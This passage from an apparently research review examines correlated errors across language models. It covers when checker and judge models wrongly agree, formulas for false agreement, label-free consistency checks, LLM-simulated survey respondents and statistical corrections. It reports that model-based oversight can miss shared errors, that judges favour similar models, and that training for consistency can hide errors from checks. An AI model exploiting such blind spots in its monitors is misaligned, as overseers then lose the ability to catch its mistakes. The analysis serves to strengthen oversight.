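| Which model starts with the error | People the trained assistant treats as annoyed |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Simulator only | 25% |
| Assistant only | 12% |
| Both | 45% |

The simulator's error alone adds 15 points through distribution shift, since the assistant started with the right idea of people. The assistant's error alone adds only 2, because practice with realistic users mostly corrects it. If the two errors acted independently, having both would give 10 + 15 + 2 = 27 percent. The remaining 18 points would be the extra harm from sharing the error.

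The researchers should also test all four assistants with the flawed simulator. It never simulates a contented person who writes tersely, so the assistant that misreads 45 percent of such people would make none of those mistakes in that test.

A planted error may be cruder than the errors models acquire naturally. To study natural errors, researchers could train assistants from two model families with simulators from both, then check whether each assistant does worse with its own family's simulator than the other assistant does. *GAUGE* (2026) used a similar comparison to show that a Claude judge favoured Claude agents. An error that both families share would not show up in this comparison, so the experiment would also need assistants that had practised with real people.

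## Why agreement between models does not show they are right

A common way to catch a model's mistakes is to compare its answers with a second model's. For example, an assistant might wrongly classify a user who wrote "just the shortcut" as annoyed. Its developer can run the conversation through another company's model and have a person review only the cases where the two disagree. This catches the mistake if the second model doesn't make it too. If both models have learned to associate a missing "please" with annoyance, both will classify the user as annoyed and no person will review the case.

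### The false agreement formula

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the term false agreement for cases in which two models accept the same false claim. Its rate depends on how often each model errs and on how much their errors overlap:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model wrongly accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is how often both would err if their errors were independent. The second is the extra overlap due to correlation, and its square roots are the standard deviations of the two models' errors. The formula comes from rearranging the definition of correlation.

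Suppose the assistant accepts 10 percent of false claims and the model checking it accepts 5 percent.

| Correlation between errors | False claims that both accept | Assistant's errors that the checker catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 95% |
| 0.3 | about 2.5% | about 75% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 50% |

The two models can't both be wrong more often than the better one is, so the limit for shared errors is 5 percent. The number of mistakes that slip through can therefore differ by a factor of ten even when the two error rates stay the same. A developer who knows only the models' accuracy can't tell which row applies.

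### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They used 71 models from HELM, a Stanford benchmark collection, and 349 from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. On HELM, where each question has three wrong options, the wrong answers matched 60 percent of the time, compared with a third by chance. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

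In a regression that accounted for accuracy and other traits, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than other pairs, by 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed more often, by about 5 points on Hugging Face and 13 on HELM.

This measure counts only the questions that both models get wrong, so two good models don't count as similar just for being right. But it doesn't measure how often they err on the same question, which false agreement depends on. A true-or-false claim has only one wrong answer, so on such claims the measure would be 100 percent for any two models. Kim and colleagues also point out that it treats all wrong answers alike. If one wrong option is nearly right, two capable models may both choose it for good reasons.

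Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that covers every question:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. A model that is 51 percent sure of an answer counts differently from one that is 99 percent sure, and two different wrong answers count as disagreement. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. With four options and 90 percent accuracy, that is 0.9 × 0.9 for the right answer plus 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 3 for the wrong ones, or about 81 percent. If observed agreement is 90 percent, the models' similarity is (0.90 − 0.81) ÷ (1 − 0.81), or a little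 under 0.5. The correction removes the agreement that comes from accuracy alone, but not the effect of a wrong option that attracts everyone.

They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the rise. The same study found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the judged models' accuracy. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this can happen when a judge without an answer key marks a wrong answer as correct because it would have given the same one.

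More recent models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 could pick the better of two replies in 400 cases with a known answer. The models were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

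Statisticians convert such a correlation into an effective number of judges, which is the number of independent judges whose average vote would have the same amount of random variation. For n judges with correlation ρ, it is n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ), so three judges with a correlation of 0.56 have an effective number of 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found an effective number of 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, while independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time.

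In that test, an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The annotators were sometimes closely divided, so a model that takes the minority reading isn't clearly mistaken. But the effective number rose only to 2.7 on items where at least 80 percent of the annotators agreed, so ambiguity can't explain most of the overlap. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

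### Two kinds of judge

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether models that work differently make different mistakes. It compared three ordinary language models that reason before answering with two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. All five scored essays, dialogues and chatbot replies that people had already rated.

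Jev got 84 of its most confident ratings wrong, and the language models gave the same wrong rating in 96.0 percent of those cases. If the errors were independent, the figure would have been 50.3 percent. For the Decider, the corresponding figures were 86.5 and 47.9 percent. The figures for independent errors account for general strictness because they are based on how often each language model gave that wrong rating to other items with the same criterion and human rating.

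These results also depend on what counts as an error. Human raters had disagreed on 62 of the 72 confident Jev errors that had several ratings, so the models may have sided with some of the raters. The researchers also gave the models adapted scoring criteria, while the raters had followed the original instructions, so all five judges could easily miss a convention they were never told about. An OpenAI model closely related to one of the other judges labeled part of the Decider's training data.

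Combining the two kinds of judge improved accuracy only slightly. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system in which the decision model keeps its confident ratings and passes the rest to a language model. The system was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even when they chose the confidence threshold after seeing the results. It saved a lot of money, but it could not correct the decision model's confident mistakes because those never reached the language model, which would usually have made the same mistakes anyway.

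### Whether another model family helps

Developers often choose a checker from a different model family, such as a Llama to check a Qwen. Gorbett and colleagues tested this practice on 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They gave the models claims with known answers, such as "Fifty-one is larger than fifty-two", and read each model's verdict from its internal activations using a probe, a simple classifier trained to separate true claims from false ones. They used two kinds of probe, one based on the difference between the average activations for true and false claims (mass-mean) and the other on logistic regression.

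| Probe | Pair of models | Error correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

With both types of probe, models from different families made less correlated errors than models from the same family, but false agreement fell slightly with one type and rose slightly with the other. This is partly because two families contained only one model each. Those models could appear only in mixed-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Without them, false agreement was 8.4 percent for both kinds of pair with logistic probes, and stayed at 9.8 and 8.9 percent with mass-mean probes.

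In the formula, false agreement is the sum of a correlation term and the product of the two models' error rates. In the mass-mean results for the remaining three families, the correlation term fell from 4.9 percent for models from the same family to 3.8 percent for models from different families, while the product of the error rates rose from 4.9 to 5.1 percent. A lower correlation can shrink only the correlation term, which was about half the total. False agreement for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so which two models are paired matters far more than whether they share a family.

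Reading the models' activations instead of their answers lowered false agreement, from 13.3 to 9.1 percent with mass-mean probes. Almost all of the drop came from the probes making fewer errors, and those errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the models' answers. The comparison also favours the probes because they had learned from labeled examples.

The benefit of using a model from a different family was small partly because the models in this study had an average error rate of about 20 percent. If one model had an error rate of 10 percent and the other 5 percent, the same drop in correlation, from 0.36 to 0.26, would cut false agreement by about a quarter, from 2.9 to 2.2 percent. Lowering the correlation therefore removes a larger share of false agreement when both models are accurate. But accurate models may not be less correlated just because they come from different developers.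 Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. In Kohli's study, the three most correlated pairs all came from different families.

Hossain and colleagues did find more independent errors when they paired leading models with small open ones. The correlation was only 0.07, but the small models were wrong about a third of the time. By the formula, two leading models with error rates of 8 percent and a correlation of 0.56 are both wrong in about 4.8 percent of cases. Replacing one of them with a small model that has an error rate of 34 percent and a correlation of 0.07 with the other lowers this to about 3.6 percent. But it also raises the share of cases where the two models disagree, all of which someone has to review, from about 6.5 percent to about 35 percent.

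### A check that needs no labels

To calculate false agreement, a developer needs to know which claims are false, and a developer who knew that wouldn't need a second model. Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that works without this knowledge. The developer pairs each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true, and asks both models about each claim separately. For example, a model may agree that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and, when asked separately, also agree that it is the larger number. One of those two answers must be wrong. If both models accept both claims, the developer can tell that they share an error without knowing which claim is false.

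Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of those 10, both models also accept the true claim. The check finds those six, which shows that the rate of false agreement is at least 6 percent. Gorbett and colleagues call this minimum the consistency floor.

In the other four pairs, suppose both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. This is a shared flip, and the verdicts alone don't distinguish it from a correct answer. They would be exactly the same if sixty-one really were larger than seventy-two and both models were right. More unlabeled verdicts don't help, because they would also look the same in either case.

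On four datasets, the check found 71 to 98 percent of the false agreement in the models' own answers. These figures overstate how well the check works, because the models said "yes" too readily and so often accepted both claims in a pair. Correcting for this lowered the range to 30 to 78 percent. With probes trained on both claims of each pair, the check found between 5 and 77 percent, depending on the probe and the dataset. Training a model to be consistent can therefore hide its errors from this check without removing them.

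Both models make the same mistake about "please". They accept the false statement "the user is annoyed" and reject the true one, "the user is not annoyed", so neither contradicts itself. The exaggerated simulator that passed a check against its own predictions was consistent in the same way.

### Looking for the errors that remain

Gorbett and colleagues also used labeled examples to train a detector that ranks the claims both models accept by how likely they are to be false, based on both models' activations. They scored it by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen false agreement above a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing scores 0.5. With mass-mean probes, the detector scored 0.82 on new claims from the dataset it was trained on. It averaged about 0.65 on datasets it had not seen.

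For short factual statements, the top tenth of the detector's list contained 78 percent of the false agreements when the detector had trained on similar statements, but 38 percent when it had trained only on other datasets. In 67 of 428 tests on unfamiliar data, the detector did worse than guessing and would have sent reviewers to the wrong claims.

The second model added nothing to the detector. A version that read only the stronger model scored slightly higher, and an ordinary probe trained to recognize true claims scored higher still, at 0.90. So the detector works because a model's activations contain signs of its own errors, and comparing two models reveals no further pattern.

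One alternative needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes. It looks at whichever probe was less certain about a claim, and ranks the claim as more suspicious the closer that probe came to rejecting it. This scored 0.77 with logistic probes and 0.71 with mass-mean probes, better than the detector did on unfamiliar data. It is a reasonable way to choose which agreements to review first, but it will miss errors that both models are sure of. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that on hard science questions, different companies' models share confident errors more often than chance would produce.

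### When the claim is about people

Nearly all of this evidence concerns questions with one right answer. "People who write 'just the shortcut' are annoyed" is neither true nor false, because some are and some aren't. A developer can turn it into a claim that is either true or false, such as "more than half of the people who write this are annoyed". But if the true share is 46 percent, a model that estimates 5 percent and one that estimates 45 percent will both correctly reject the claim, though the first estimate is far off.

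Comparing the models' estimates directly avoids this problem but still misses shared errors. Suppose 20 percent of contented users would write the bare message, and two models estimate 4 and 6 percent. Both estimates contain a shared error of −15 points, plus an individual error of −1 or +1. Subtracting one estimate from the other removes the shared error and leaves a reassuringly small gap of 2 points. Averaging them removes the individual errors but keeps the shared one. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a general version of this for models that score replies. Without further assumptions, nobody can identify an error common to all the models from their scores alone. Disagreement among models that simulate survey respondents likewise reveals only the errors they don't share.

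Models can also agree where people don't. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, compared the sentences that models consider important with the ones that people had highlighted for their own purposes in 120 web documents. In a typical document of 70 sentences, where each reader or model chose 14, two readers shared about four choices, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared nearly nine. Some of this overlap comes from a shared preference for sentences in certain positions or of a certain length. Excluding that part, the figures were 0.6 for the readers and 2.8 for the models. None of the 18 models in the main comparison agreed with readers detectably more than readers agreed with one another.

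The gap in agreement is smaller than it looks, because the researchers used each model's top choices but a random selection of each reader's highlights. When they also selected the models' choices at random, the models' agreement fell from five times the readers' to three times. The models were also all told to rank sentences by importance, while the readers were not. But when the researchers asked a model to predict what a reader would highlight, it matched real readers no better. No set of sentences is correct here, so the models' agreement isn't in itself a shared error, but it would become one if a developer took it as evidence that most readers care about those sentences.

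The consistency check is harder to use on claims about people because their opposites are harder to write. "The user is annoyed" and "the user is in a good mood" can both be false. A user can also be annoyed and want brevity, so a model that accepts both of those claims is correct, but the check reports an error. Claims about shares can have exact opposites, such as "more than 90 percent of this group agrees" and "90 percent or less agrees". But a model that homogenizes the group will accept the first and reject the second without contradicting itself. If the true share is 60 percent and the checker homogenizes too, the result is another shared flip.

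Questionnaires contain a looser kind of opposite, because psychologists word some statements in reverse, so that agreeing with them means the opposite of agreeing with the rest. In *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), models answered such a questionnaire as Lithuanian employees, with 13 of its 68 statements worded in reverse. Real people sometimes agree with both a statement and its reverse, out of carelessness or a habit of agreeing, so a simulated employee who fails the consistency check this way isn't certain to be wrong. It is an error in the simulation only if simulated employees do it more often than real ones.

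## Measuring and correcting shared error with real people's answers

The false agreement formula requires true answers, and for claims about people, those have to come from people themselves, through their survey answers, records of what they did, or their own accounts of what they meant. A collection of these answers is a human reference. Collecting one takes time and money, and collecting a new one for every group and question would defeat the purpose of simulating. The practical questions are therefore how much we can learn from a small reference and whether answers from some groups can correct a simulation of others.

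### Three parts of an error

In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) measured how much error six simulators share. The simulators were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two models from Mistral, and one each from Google and Alibaba. Each answered 60 questions from two international surveys as a random person from one of 12 countries, including Japan, Kenya, Mexico and the United States. Zerhoudi repeated the prompts to get a distribution of answers for each country and compared it with the published distribution.

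The error is the simulated share of people who give an answer, minus the real share. Zerhoudi splits it into three parts:

error = a + p + m

For each answer to each question, the first part, a, is the average error over all simulators and countries. The second, p, is how much the simulators' average error in one country differs from a. The third, m, is how much one simulator's error differs from the simulators' average in that country.

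Suppose 50 percent of people in one country and 40 percent in another trust their government. One model estimates 66 and 60 percent, and a second estimates 62 and 52. The four errors are 16, 20, 12 and 12 points, and their average, a, is 15. The average error is 14 in the first country and 16 in the second, so p is −1 in the first and +1 in the second. Each model's difference from the two-model average, m, is ±2 points in the first country and ±4 in the second. Comparing the models with each other reveals only m, which is smaller here than the error they share.

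In the real data, the error common to all six simulators, a and p, made up 58 percent of the error variance. Of this shared error, 65 percent was a, which is the same in every country, and the rest was p, which varies by country. So a made up about 38 percent of all the error variance and p about a fifth. The remaining 42 percent was specific to individual simulators.

### Why disagreement works better for contrasts

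Zerhoudi then tested whether disagreement between the simulators could identify bad estimates. Each estimate was the average of the six simulators, and its error was its distance from the truth. Because both the surveys and the simulations are samples, each error has a 95 percent confidence interval. An estimate counted as valid if the whole interval was within 10 percentage points, invalid if the whole interval was outside that limit, and unresolved otherwise.

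The measure of success was the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the simulators disagree more about a randomly chosen invalid estimate than about a randomly chosen valid one. Guessing scores 0.5. The AUC was 0.71 for levels in a single country and 0.87 for contrasts between two countries.

The constant error explains much of this gap. It shifts all the simulators' estimates by the same amount, so it makes a level wrong without causing any disagreement, but it cancels in a contrast. In the example about trust, the models' average estimates are 64 and 56 percent. The difference of 8 points is close to the true difference of 10, even though both levels are about 15 points too high.

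Contrasts were not much more accurate than levels, however, with an average error of 16.6 points compared with 19.9. A contrast removes *a* but contains *p* twice, once for each country. In the average of the six simulators, *p* makes up 35 percent of the squared error. If the two countries' values of *p* are unrelated, a contrast should have about 70 percent of a level's squared error, or 84 percent of its typical error, which is close to the observed 83 percent.

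Errors also cancel in a contrast only if they point in the same direction. In the earlier example of a model that exaggerated the gap between Republicans and Democrats, the errors were −30 and +10 points, so the contrast was off by 40 points. Zerhoudi compared only countries, so disagreement may be a worse guide to contrasts between groups that models tend to stereotype.

In one of Zerhoudi's own checks, which included only the simulators' favourite answer to each question, the AUC fell sharply to 0.61 for contrasts and 0.35 for levels. A value below 0.5 means the simulators tended to disagree less about the invalid estimates than about the valid ones. Homogenization could cause this, because models that all inflate the majority answer will agree closely on a figure that is too high. But choosing the simulators' favourite answer also tends to select overestimates, so the check doesn't isolate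 the cause.

Disagreement is therefore useful mainly for deciding what to check first. Among all contrasts with a clear verdict, 63.7 percent were invalid. Sending the most disputed 20 percent of contrasts to humans lowered this share to 54.8 percent among the rest. About half of the remaining contrasts had no clear verdict.

### Borrowing a correction from other countries

Since much of the error is the same everywhere, real answers from some countries should help correct the estimates for others. Zerhoudi calculated the simulators' average error on each answer in seven countries, then subtracted it from their estimates for the other five. The average error in those five fell from 19.4 to 12.9 points, close to the decomposition's prediction of about 12 points, allowing for the use of only seven countries to estimate a. Subtracting the errors for unrelated questions instead raised the average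 error to 24.6 points, so the correction worked because it was specific to each question.

The correction helped most on questions where the error had varied little among the first seven countries. It removed 12.3 points of error in the third of questions where the error varied least, and 1.9 points in the third where it varied most. A developer can therefore use the first set of countries to estimate which corrections are likely to work in other countries.

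The simulators' estimates became a third more accurate, but the simulators disagreed exactly as much as before because the correction moved all their estimates in the same way.

The same reasoning could apply to the mistake about "please". If simulated contented users omit "please" less often than real ones do, and the gap is about the same in every group, asking real users in a few groups would be enough to correct the estimate for all of them. But if the gap is large only for people typing on phones, a correction based on other users would miss most of it. Zerhoudi's evidence also comes only from published surveys that predate the study, and the six models are no longer among the strongest.

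### A few real answers or many more models

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested 16 simulators, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and expressed their accuracy as a number of people. A simulator is worth r respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of r people:

r = V ÷ G

V is the average variance of one person's answer, and G is the simulator's average squared error. On a yes/no question that splits 60 to 40, a simulator as accurate as a sample of 23 respondents would typically be off by about 10 percentage points.

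On 961 questions from older surveys, each simulator was as accurate as a sample of between 6 and 23 real respondents. If their errors had been unrelated, combining all 16 simulators would have been as accurate as a sample of 207. The best weighted combination matched a sample of only 25, barely better than the best simulator alone. When the best simulator was off by more than five points, the second best erred in the same direction 93 percent of the time.

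Real answers helped far more than combining models did, even when they were answers to other questions. On 246 questions from a weekly American poll, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31 respondents. Combining it with 12 other models raised this to 33. Adding the real results of three other questions from the same poll to Claude's prompt raised the figure to 38.5, and adding half of the poll raised it to 50.5.

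A shared error is harmful when you combine models but useful when you have a real answer to a related question. Bang and colleagues call the simplest correction an anchor:

anchored estimate = related real result + (simulated target − simulated related result)

For example, suppose 55 percent of a country supports a policy, but a model estimates 70 percent for the country and 76 percent for its young people. The anchored estimate for young people is 55 + (76 − 70) = 61 percent. The subtraction cancels any error that the two simulated figures share.

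If the errors are equally large and have a correlation of ρ, averaging two models multiplies the worth of a single model by 2 ÷ (1 + ρ), while anchoring multiplies it by 1 ÷ (2(1 − ρ)). At a correlation of 0.8, averaging in a second model raises the worth by 11 percent, while anchoring multiplies it by 2.5. When the correlation is below 0.5, anchoring makes the estimate worse, because it adds more error from the related question than it cancels from the original one.

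The effect was largest for subgroups. Claude Fable 5.2 alone was worth 27 people from the group, and using the real national result as the estimate for every group was worth 15. Anchoring the model on the national result was worth 116, and putting that result in the prompt was worth 163. The last finding seems to conflict with Verasight's experiment, in which a national estimate in the prompt made the simulated people's answers converge. The results probably differ because Verasight asked for each simulated person's answer, whereas Bang and colleagues asked for the percentages in each group.

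These gains held up on two later polls that the researchers had set aside. But the subgroup results come from a single American pollster, and the same sample of people answered both the questions in the prompt and the ones the model had to answer, so matching any peculiarity of that sample counted as a success. The averages also hide some very bad estimates. On the older surveys, the worst tenth of questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error.

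### Repeatable results can still be wrong

A cheaper check is to run the simulation again and see whether the results hold. *Consistently Wrong* (2026), on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, summarises a test of this by Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr. They ran the same survey on plant-based meat alternatives with three weekly waves of real people, and generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini.

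When a single prompt produced a whole batch of respondents, the synthetic results passed 59 percent of the checks for consistency between waves. A two-stage method, which first wrote a diverse set of personas and then expanded it, passed 86 percent, compared with 87 percent for real people's answers. But the two-stage method mostly made the simulations more internally consistent, and the average score for agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 for nearly every way of generating the data.

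Simulating more people can make matters worse, because it makes a wrong answer look more precise. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which 45 percent of real people say "yes", but each simulated person does so with a probability of 50 percent. A 95 percent confidence interval from 100 simulated people contains the true figure 81 percent of the time. With 1,000 simulated people, the interval is narrower and contains the true figure only 11 percent of the time.

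Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Survey Simulations*, limit the number of simulated answers so that the interval stays wide enough to allow for the simulator's error. They set the limit using questions with known human answers. But according to Hou and Wang, this kind of guarantee holds on average over many questions. For example, intervals that contain the truth 99 percent of the time on nine tenths of questions and 59 percent of the time on the rest still average 95 percent.

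### Where in the process the error arises

Survey researchers have long sorted errors by source, in a scheme called total survey error. *TED-On* (2019), which adapts the scheme to traces of online behaviour, describes two main branches. Measurement errors arise when the questions or answers fail to capture what the researcher wants to know, and representation errors when the people who answer differ from the population.

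*Total Simulated Survey Error* (2026), by Sen and colleagues, extends the scheme to simulated surveys. As Suchecki and Florès describe it, the framework traces errors to particular design stages across a simulation's life cycle. Sen and colleagues tried it on voting in the 2024 American election. Of the design choices, whether the personas included attitudes, such as party identification and ideology, had the strongest and most consistent effect on performance.

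Sorting errors this way helps because two of them can hide each other. Hou and Wang illustrate this with a population of two equal groups, in which 30 percent of one and 70 percent of the other agree with something, so true agreement is 50 percent. In the simulation, the first group makes up 70 percent of the people, and agreement is 10 points too high in both groups:

0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 80 = 52 percent

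The total is almost right. If a researcher corrects the group sizes, the result rises to 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 80 = 60 percent. The simulated population is now more realistic, but the estimate is worse, because the error in group sizes had been cancelling most of the other error. A developer who judged changes only by the total would probably undo the correction.

### Correcting an estimate with a random sample

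Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a way to combine a model's predictions with a smaller set of real observations. For a survey average, the formula is:

corrected estimate = average prediction for everyone + average of (real answer − predicted answer) in the human sample

Suppose a simulation of a large population estimates that 80 percent support a policy. Researchers also ask 200 randomly chosen people whether they support it. The simulation predicted that 79 percent of these people would say "yes", but only 62 percent did. The prediction was 17 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the population is 80 − 17 = 63 percent.

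The method doesn't require the model to be accurate, because a bias in the predictions appears in both terms and cancels on average, as long as the human sample is random. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) found that the method's error rates matched the claimed rates, whereas those of an earlier correction method did so only when the predictions met very strong assumptions.

Removing the bias doesn't necessarily make the estimate more precise than the survey alone. The corrected estimate's precision depends on how much the differences between real and predicted answers vary from person to person. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, each difference is −1, 0 or 1. If the standard deviation of these differences is 0.5, the standard error for 200 respondents is 0.5 ÷ √200, or 3.5 percentage points. The survey's own estimate of 62 percent has a standard error of 3.4 points. For a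 subgroup of 20 people, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 11 points, which is too large to reveal most of the errors by group in the earlier studies.

The simulator in this example isn't especially bad. It predicted the right answer for about 72 percent of the people, while always guessing "yes" would have been right for 62 percent. The correlation between its predictions and the real answers is 0.38. This formula adds precision only if that correlation is higher than a threshold, which is half the ratio of the predictions' standard deviation to the real answers' standard deviation. Here the threshold is 0.42.

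*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) reduces the risk of losing precision by giving the predictions a weight between zero and one, according to how useful they are. In the example, the best weight is about 0.46, which gives an estimate of 62.5 percent and a standard error of 3.2 points. With the best weight and a very large number of predictions, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ² times what it would be without predictions, where ρ is the correlation between predicted and real answers. The table shows how many people a survey without predictions would need to be as precise as a survey of 200 that uses them this way.

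| Correlation with the real answers | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 208 |
| 0.38 | 234 |
| 0.58 | about 300 |
| 0.71 | about 400 |

Simulation therefore adds precision when it predicts which individuals will give which answer, and current simulators do this poorly. Peng and colleagues' digital twins had a correlation of only about 0.2, and Suchecki and Florès's personas had correlations of 0.26 and 0.28. In a diet study that Hou and Wang describe, simulation with a tuned weight improved precision as much as adding about 14 percent more participants, but giving the predictions full weight made the estimate less precise than the survey alone.

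The mixed subjects design, which Broska, Howes and van Loon proposed in 2025, brings this approach to behavioural research. Researchers recruit some human participants, then use a model to predict their responses and those of a usually larger number of simulated participants. The human responses determine how much weight the predictions get. Such a study could detect a small effect at lower cost, but only if the predictions are informative.

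Researchers could apply the whole sample's correction to a small subgroup. If the simulation predicts 85 percent support in the group of 20, subtracting the overall error of 17 points gives 68 percent. This is the same idea as the anchor, and it avoids most of the noise from having only 20 people. But it assumes that the simulation's error is the same for this group as for the whole sample, which is doubtful wherever there is demographic skew.

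These methods also correct only the final estimate, not the simulated people, so an assistant that used those simulated people to interpret a user would still start from the wrong likelihoods. Fine-tuning a simulator on real messages changes the simulated people directly, but without any statistical guarantee.

### What past studies can't guarantee

Many researchers first show that a simulation reproduces some known human results, then use it for a new question without collecting human answers. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, argue that this initial check can't rule out systematic bias in the new results, even under optimistic conditions. They cite a large replication by Cui and colleagues in which models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects from published experiments. But the simulations also produced significant results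 for up to 83 percent of the effects that were not significant among people, depending on the model. A test limited to effects that were significant among people would have missed these mismatches.

Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren make a similar point in a 2026 paper on simulating A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. As Zerhoudi summarises it, validation on past studies can't certify how a simulator will perform on new ones. A past study may be easier than the next one for reasons unrelated to understanding people. For instance, Bang and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, but only 13 to 79 on the other six survey programmes. The model may have memorised results from the General Social Survey, which is widely cited.

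The caution also applies to Zerhoudi's correction, which assumes that errors in one set of countries resemble those in another. Prediction-powered inference avoids this problem because it uses new human answers to the question being studied. Hullman and colleagues still see a use for uncorrected simulations in exploratory work, such as finding flaws in a study's design or choosing which of many ideas to test on people.

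### A proposed audit for assistants

Surveys can show where a model simulates people inaccurately, but not whether an assistant misreads its users in the same way. The audit proposed below is meant to test whether it does.

First, the developer records what the assistant inferred. After the assistant has replied, the same model receives a copy of the conversation and gives a probability for each item on a fixed list of intents and moods, such as "wants a short answer" and "is annoyed". The developer uses a copy because Vitali and Banaji found that the order of questions can change a model's conclusions. The stated inference may still differ from whatever shaped the reply, so the developer should also record what the assistant did, such as whether it apologised.

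The developer then asks a random sample of users what they meant, using the same list and without showing them the model's guess. The sample has to be random because one drawn from complaints, or from conversations on which several models disagree, would miss errors that nobody noticed. The developer can invite more people from small groups if it weights the results to correct for this.

The next step is to measure the error for each group, including its direction. For example, a model that mistakes 30 percent of contented users in one group for annoyed ones has a different fault from a model that fails to notice annoyance. Users should state their own group if they are willing, because a model often can't identify it from a conversation, and its mistakes would make the comparison between groups less accurate.

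Finally, the developer measures how well the same model simulates those groups. Suppose contented users in one group write tersely 40 percent of the time, but only 12 percent of the time in the model's simulations. In another group, the figures are 20 and 18 percent. If simulation errors carry over to interpretation, the model should mistake contented users for annoyed ones more often in the first group. Across all the groups, larger simulation errors should go with more of these misreadings. The developer should measure the two kinds of error on different users, because an unusual sample could otherwise distort both and create a correlation on its own.

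The audit would need many groups. With only eight, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 before it clearly differs from zero, and with 20 it has to exceed 0.44. Each group also needs enough people, because noise in the misreading rates would make any real correlation look weaker. A misreading rate of 20 percent among 100 users has a standard error of 4 points. A strong correlation could also arise just because some groups are hard for any method to predict. To check for this, the developer could train a simple classifier on real messages and see whether it misreads the same groups.

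Prediction-powered inference could make the estimate more precise without asking more users. A judge model would check all the assistant's conversations for misreadings, and the users' answers would correct its estimate of how common they are. If the judge has the same blind spot as the assistant, its predictions will add little precision, but they won't bias the result as long as the users who answer are a random sample.

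The users who answer probably won't be representative of those who don't. An annoyed user may close the window without answering, and may also be someone the assistant misread. Suppose the developer asks 1,000 users and 300 answer, of whom the assistant misread 30. The rate among those who answered is 10 percent, but the rate among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 3 to 73 percent, depending on how many of the other 700 it misread. Ordinary surveys also suffer from nonresponse. *The Anatomy and Evolution of Survey Error* lists it as one of four broad sources of error, along with incomplete coverage of the population, skipped questions and inaccurate answers.

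Hou and Wang describe a way to report such uncertainty. The developer states how far the people who answered could plausibly differ from their whole group and gives the resulting range. If they could differ by up to 5 points in each group, a comparison between two groups could be off by 10 points, so observed rates of 10 and 18 percent wouldn't establish a difference. The developer could narrow the range by offering payment to a random sample of the users who didn't answer and comparing their answers with those already collected.

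The audit also combines private conversations with personal details. Because a combination of ordinary attributes can identify someone, Hou and Wang advise researchers to limit profile information to what people have consented to and the research requires, and to restrict access before sending it to an outside model. The developer could ask for separate consent to this audit, then delete the text and keep only the user's group, the inferred intent and the reported intent. Withholding results for very small groups would further protect their members, but those may be the groups the model misreads most.

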